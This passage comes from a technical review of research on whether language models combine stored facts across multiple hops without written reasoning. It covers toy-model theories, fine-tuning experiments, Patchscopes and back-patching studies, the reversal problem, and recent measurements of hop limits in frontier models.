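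Balesni and colleagues favor an explanation close to the one-layer theories. In their account, training on "Russ is married to Hay" produces a vector that makes "Hay" likely as the next word, but nothing makes that vector resemble the one the model has after reading "Hay". In the one-layer theories, identity bridges close this gap between the two vectors.

### Which results do the one-layer theories predict?

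The same models did better when the facts reached them in other ways:

| Source of the two facts | Immediate two-hop answers | What the one-layer theories imply |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance | Failure without identity bridges |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance | Success, through a direct link from subject to answer |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance | Nothing, because they concern stored facts |
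| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% | Depends on what pretraining supplies |

The failure in the top row fits the theories, but it also fits the research on eight-layer networks. The training data had one two-hop example for every two single facts, far below the ratio at which those networks learned to combine facts. Many training answers also repeated the name in the question, as in "Hay was born in Showing". This resembles an identity bridge, but a pretrained model can complete it by copying. Copying also seems to be why plain identity bridges failed when Ma and colleagues tried to teach Llama reversed facts.

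In the same-document condition, the marriage always came before the birthplace, so Russ's name was already in Llama's context whenever it had to predict the city. Balesni and colleagues suspect that Llama learned a direct link from Russ to the city. If so, the theories predict this success, but it involves no second hop.

The bottom row is the most informative. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, each set linking invented people to real things through one relation, such as a favorite programming language. After fine-tuning on one set, Llama had to answer questions such as when Nadia's favorite language was released. It recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so a score of 20% means that it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

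The one-layer theories have trouble explaining the top and bottom rows together. If pretraining supplies a substitute for identity bridges, as Lin and colleagues suggest, then two new facts should also combine. If it doesn't, the new fact about Nadia shouldn't combine with anything. Pretraining might supply a substitute for "Scala", a language the model has read about many times, but not for "Hay" as the name of a person. The work on eight-layer networks explains both rows more directly. In those networks, a fact the model had seen only on its own could serve as the first hop, but the second hop had to be a fact already stored in the upper layers. This explanation also predicts failure when the known fact comes first and the new fact second, which these experiments didn't test.

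Balesni and colleagues regard the 20% as unequivocal evidence of two-hop reasoning, because no text could have contained the answers. The models couldn't have memorized the answers, then, but they could still have used the shortcut in the one-layer theories, where Nadia's internal vector comes to resemble Scala's and so brings up the facts about Scala. Each model learned only one relation about each person, the condition under which this shortcut works. Lin and colleagues also found signs of such direct links in fine-tuned models. A stricter test would teach a model both Nadia's favorite language and her country of birth, then ask when the language was released and what the country's capital is.

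### What pretraining has to supply

The experiment with half-invented chains builds on *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). A model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng and colleagues attribute this ability to an *extractive structure*, which they argue models learn during pretraining. In this structure, *informative* components store the new fact as a change in their weights, *upstream* components query the informative components, and *downstream* components process their output.

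A one-layer model cannot have this division, because the same matrix stores the fact and produces the answer. That may be why we can conclude so little from its theorems about fine-tuning a model that already has useful mechanisms. Feng and colleagues also found that models can learn new facts in both early and late layers, and that where the facts are stored affects how they generalize. A fact stored early could serve as a first hop and one stored late as a second hop, which would make pretrained models more flexible than the eight-layer networks.

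*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates *active* facts, which support new inferences, from *inert* ones, which the model can only recall. The best predictor of generalization was whether a linear function could read the fact from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. It was a better predictor than recall, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appeared. This fits the idea of feature alignment, since two people whose vectors share a readable "lives in Tokyo" component are already partly aligned. But the result is a correlation across facts, and some other property of well-learned facts could produce both the linearity and the generalization.

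### Does a model need to see each person in two-hop text?

Karmim and colleagues, whose models could combine facts only about people who had appeared in two-hop sentences during pretraining, also varied the form of those sentences. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. The models practiced two-hop questions about three quarters of the people in the two-hop sentences (the first group). The table shows their scores on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group, who had appeared only in plain biographies:

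| Additional text about the first group | First group, new questions | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop sentences that omit the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

Three-hop accuracy never exceeded 2%. A Llama-style model gave similar results. Larger models did no better. Without the additional text, GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights all scored 1% on the held-out group, even after training on two-hop questions.

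The second row seems to conflict with the success of Balesni and colleagues' same-document training, which also named the bridge entity. A likely reason for the difference is that their training data never gave the spouse's birthplace without the first person's name, so the model could use either name to predict the city. In the biographies, the friend's birthday also appeared without the first person's name. Once a sentence had named the friend, the model could predict the birthday from that name, and linking the birthday to the first person would not have improved the prediction.

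Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to two-hop text in pretraining is necessary. Their design doesn't show whether the person asked about, the bridge entity, or both need that exposure, because each person's friends and enemies came from the same group as that person, so a question about a held-out person also had a held-out bridge entity. Nadia never appeared in two-hop text, yet Llama could sometimes combine her favorite language with facts about that language. This suggests that only the bridge entity needs the exposure. Giving held-out people a friend who did appear in two-hop text would test this.

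### A two-hop question with the facts in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't need to have stored either of them, but the task is still hard for models of moderate size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the rest were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

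The test prompt contains the birth years of three people, followed by statements that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of one of these others. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. With no other text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-weight transformers scored within five percentage points of that, even at its best learning rate. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the models scored at least 99% when a short prompt gave the year directly.

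The three-layer transformer of Guo and colleagues learned a similar lookup almost perfectly, because its training consisted of nothing else. The architecture can therefore do the task, but training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text apparently doesn't reward it enough for the model to learn it. This broadly agrees with the toy models, since what training rewards matters more here than what the network can represent. But the theories of stored facts don't explain the result, because they attribute failure to a missing link in the weights, and here the model only has to use facts given in seven short sentences.

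The limit is also specific to these models. Balesni and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model that answered some two-hop questions using facts in the prompt, even when the prompt also contained ten irrelevant chains. Llama models of that generation were trained on about fifteen times as much text as the models with this limit.

### Does the bridge entity come first?

The networks that learned two-hop questions from scratch looked up the bridge entity in their lower layers and the answer in their upper ones. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same sequence in six pretrained models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used *Patchscopes*, which moves an internal vector into a second prompt, where the model describes in words what the vector represents. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with the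 first relation missing (in this example, from "The spouse of Imagine is"), which removes the cases that the one-layer shortcut would explain.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the vector at "Imagine" first represented John Lennon around layer 8, and the vector at the last word first represented Yoko Ono around layer 17. Across the models, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, including many where the model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the two-hop question wrong.

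Biran and colleagues suggest that these failures occur when the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that store the fact about his wife. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one so the model could process it again. This *back-patching* produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

The result supports the idea that the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, as Zhang and colleagues found in their eight-layer networks. But the percentages are based on a lenient criterion. A question counted as rescued if any combination of layers worked, and some of the 496 combinations in a 32-layer model may work by luck. The evidence that the bridge entity appears too late in failed questions is also weak. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared three layers later in failed questions than in successful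 ones. In the other five models, the difference was about two layers or less, and in two of them the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to longer questions and often found the answer in earlier layers than the bridge entity. Its results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

| Hops | First bridge entity readable at the subject (mean layer) | Answer readable at the last word (mean layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
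|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

If a model looked up one entity after another, it could not find the answer to a four-hop question before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that early layers use the whole question to recall many related entities at once, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. On this view, an early trace of the answer is a tentative result, and back-patching helps by strengthening it rather than by letting the model perform another lookup step.

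The two studies conflict less for two-hop questions, where both find that the bridge entity comes first on average. For longer questions, the answer comes before the first bridge entity on average in Llama 3, while in GPT-J the bridge entity came first for every number of hops. Yet when Liu and colleagues disturbed the early-layer vectors at the end of the question, the older GPT-J became much less likely to give the right answer, and Llama 3 was affected far less. Llama 3 therefore shows the inversion most clearly but seems to rely little on the early answer, which is a gap in the new account.

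Patchscopes also shows only what a vector can be made to express, and an early layer may produce a common country or city by chance. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful outputs. Unlike Biran and colleagues, however, they did not remove questions whose subject is directly associated with the answer, so some early answers may come from shortcuts. A pretrained model can probably both reason in steps and use shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-step circuits alongside shortcuts.

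### Reversed questions in frontier models

The one-layer theory predicts that a model can't produce a reversed fact if it trained on that fact in only one direction. Real facts usually appear in both directions in training data, so large models don't score zero on reversed questions, but they still answer them less accurately than direct ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study first checked whether a model could complete the fact in its original passage. It then asked for the entity that came second in the passage (a direct question) and for the one that came first (a reversed question).

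GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts in context, but without written reasoning they did not consistently answer questions about roughly 25% to 33% of them. Reversed questions accounted for a large share of these failures. When the same questions came with four answer options, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the reversed facts but can't retrieve them. Another explanation is that the models store each fact in only one direction. Suppose a model has stored only that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To answer which band played its first gig there, it would need a link from the club to the band. If "Oasis" is among the options, it can use the link it already has from the band to the club. Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could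 not recall directly, and it helped especially with reversed questions. One-way storage would also explain this, because a model that writes down candidate bands can check each one in the forward direction.

### How many hops can frontier models make now?

Until recently, models' accuracy when answering two-hop questions immediately depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Countries appear in text as the subject of many different facts, which fits the finding that models need training on the bridge entity in that role.

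Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) reported much better results with numbers as bridge entities. A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Few texts are likely to have contained such a combination, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
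|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, all the models were at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both did best when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The extra tokens add no information and no layers, so neither missing facts nor missing depth can fully explain the failures. They do give the model more positions at which to look things up. The toy models answer from a single position, so they don't cover the effect of adding more.

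By September 2026, the limit had moved again. Subramani wrote 24 new questions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens in any of the answers. One series started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city less directly:

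| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. This test was informal and had few questions, but its results are consistent with those of a larger one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) found that Astra was much better than earlier models at tasks with many dependent steps, including lookups over several hops. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

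Subramani thinks Astra is a looped transformer and suspects that looping especially helps a model work through several steps without writing them out. Raschka, writing that month, still treated Astra's architecture as rumor. A loop would give the model several chances to use facts stored in its early layers, which is how looping fixed the second hop in the eight-layer networks. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, not to recurrence. Settling this would take two models that differ only in the loop, and Astra and Sol may also differ in size, data and training.
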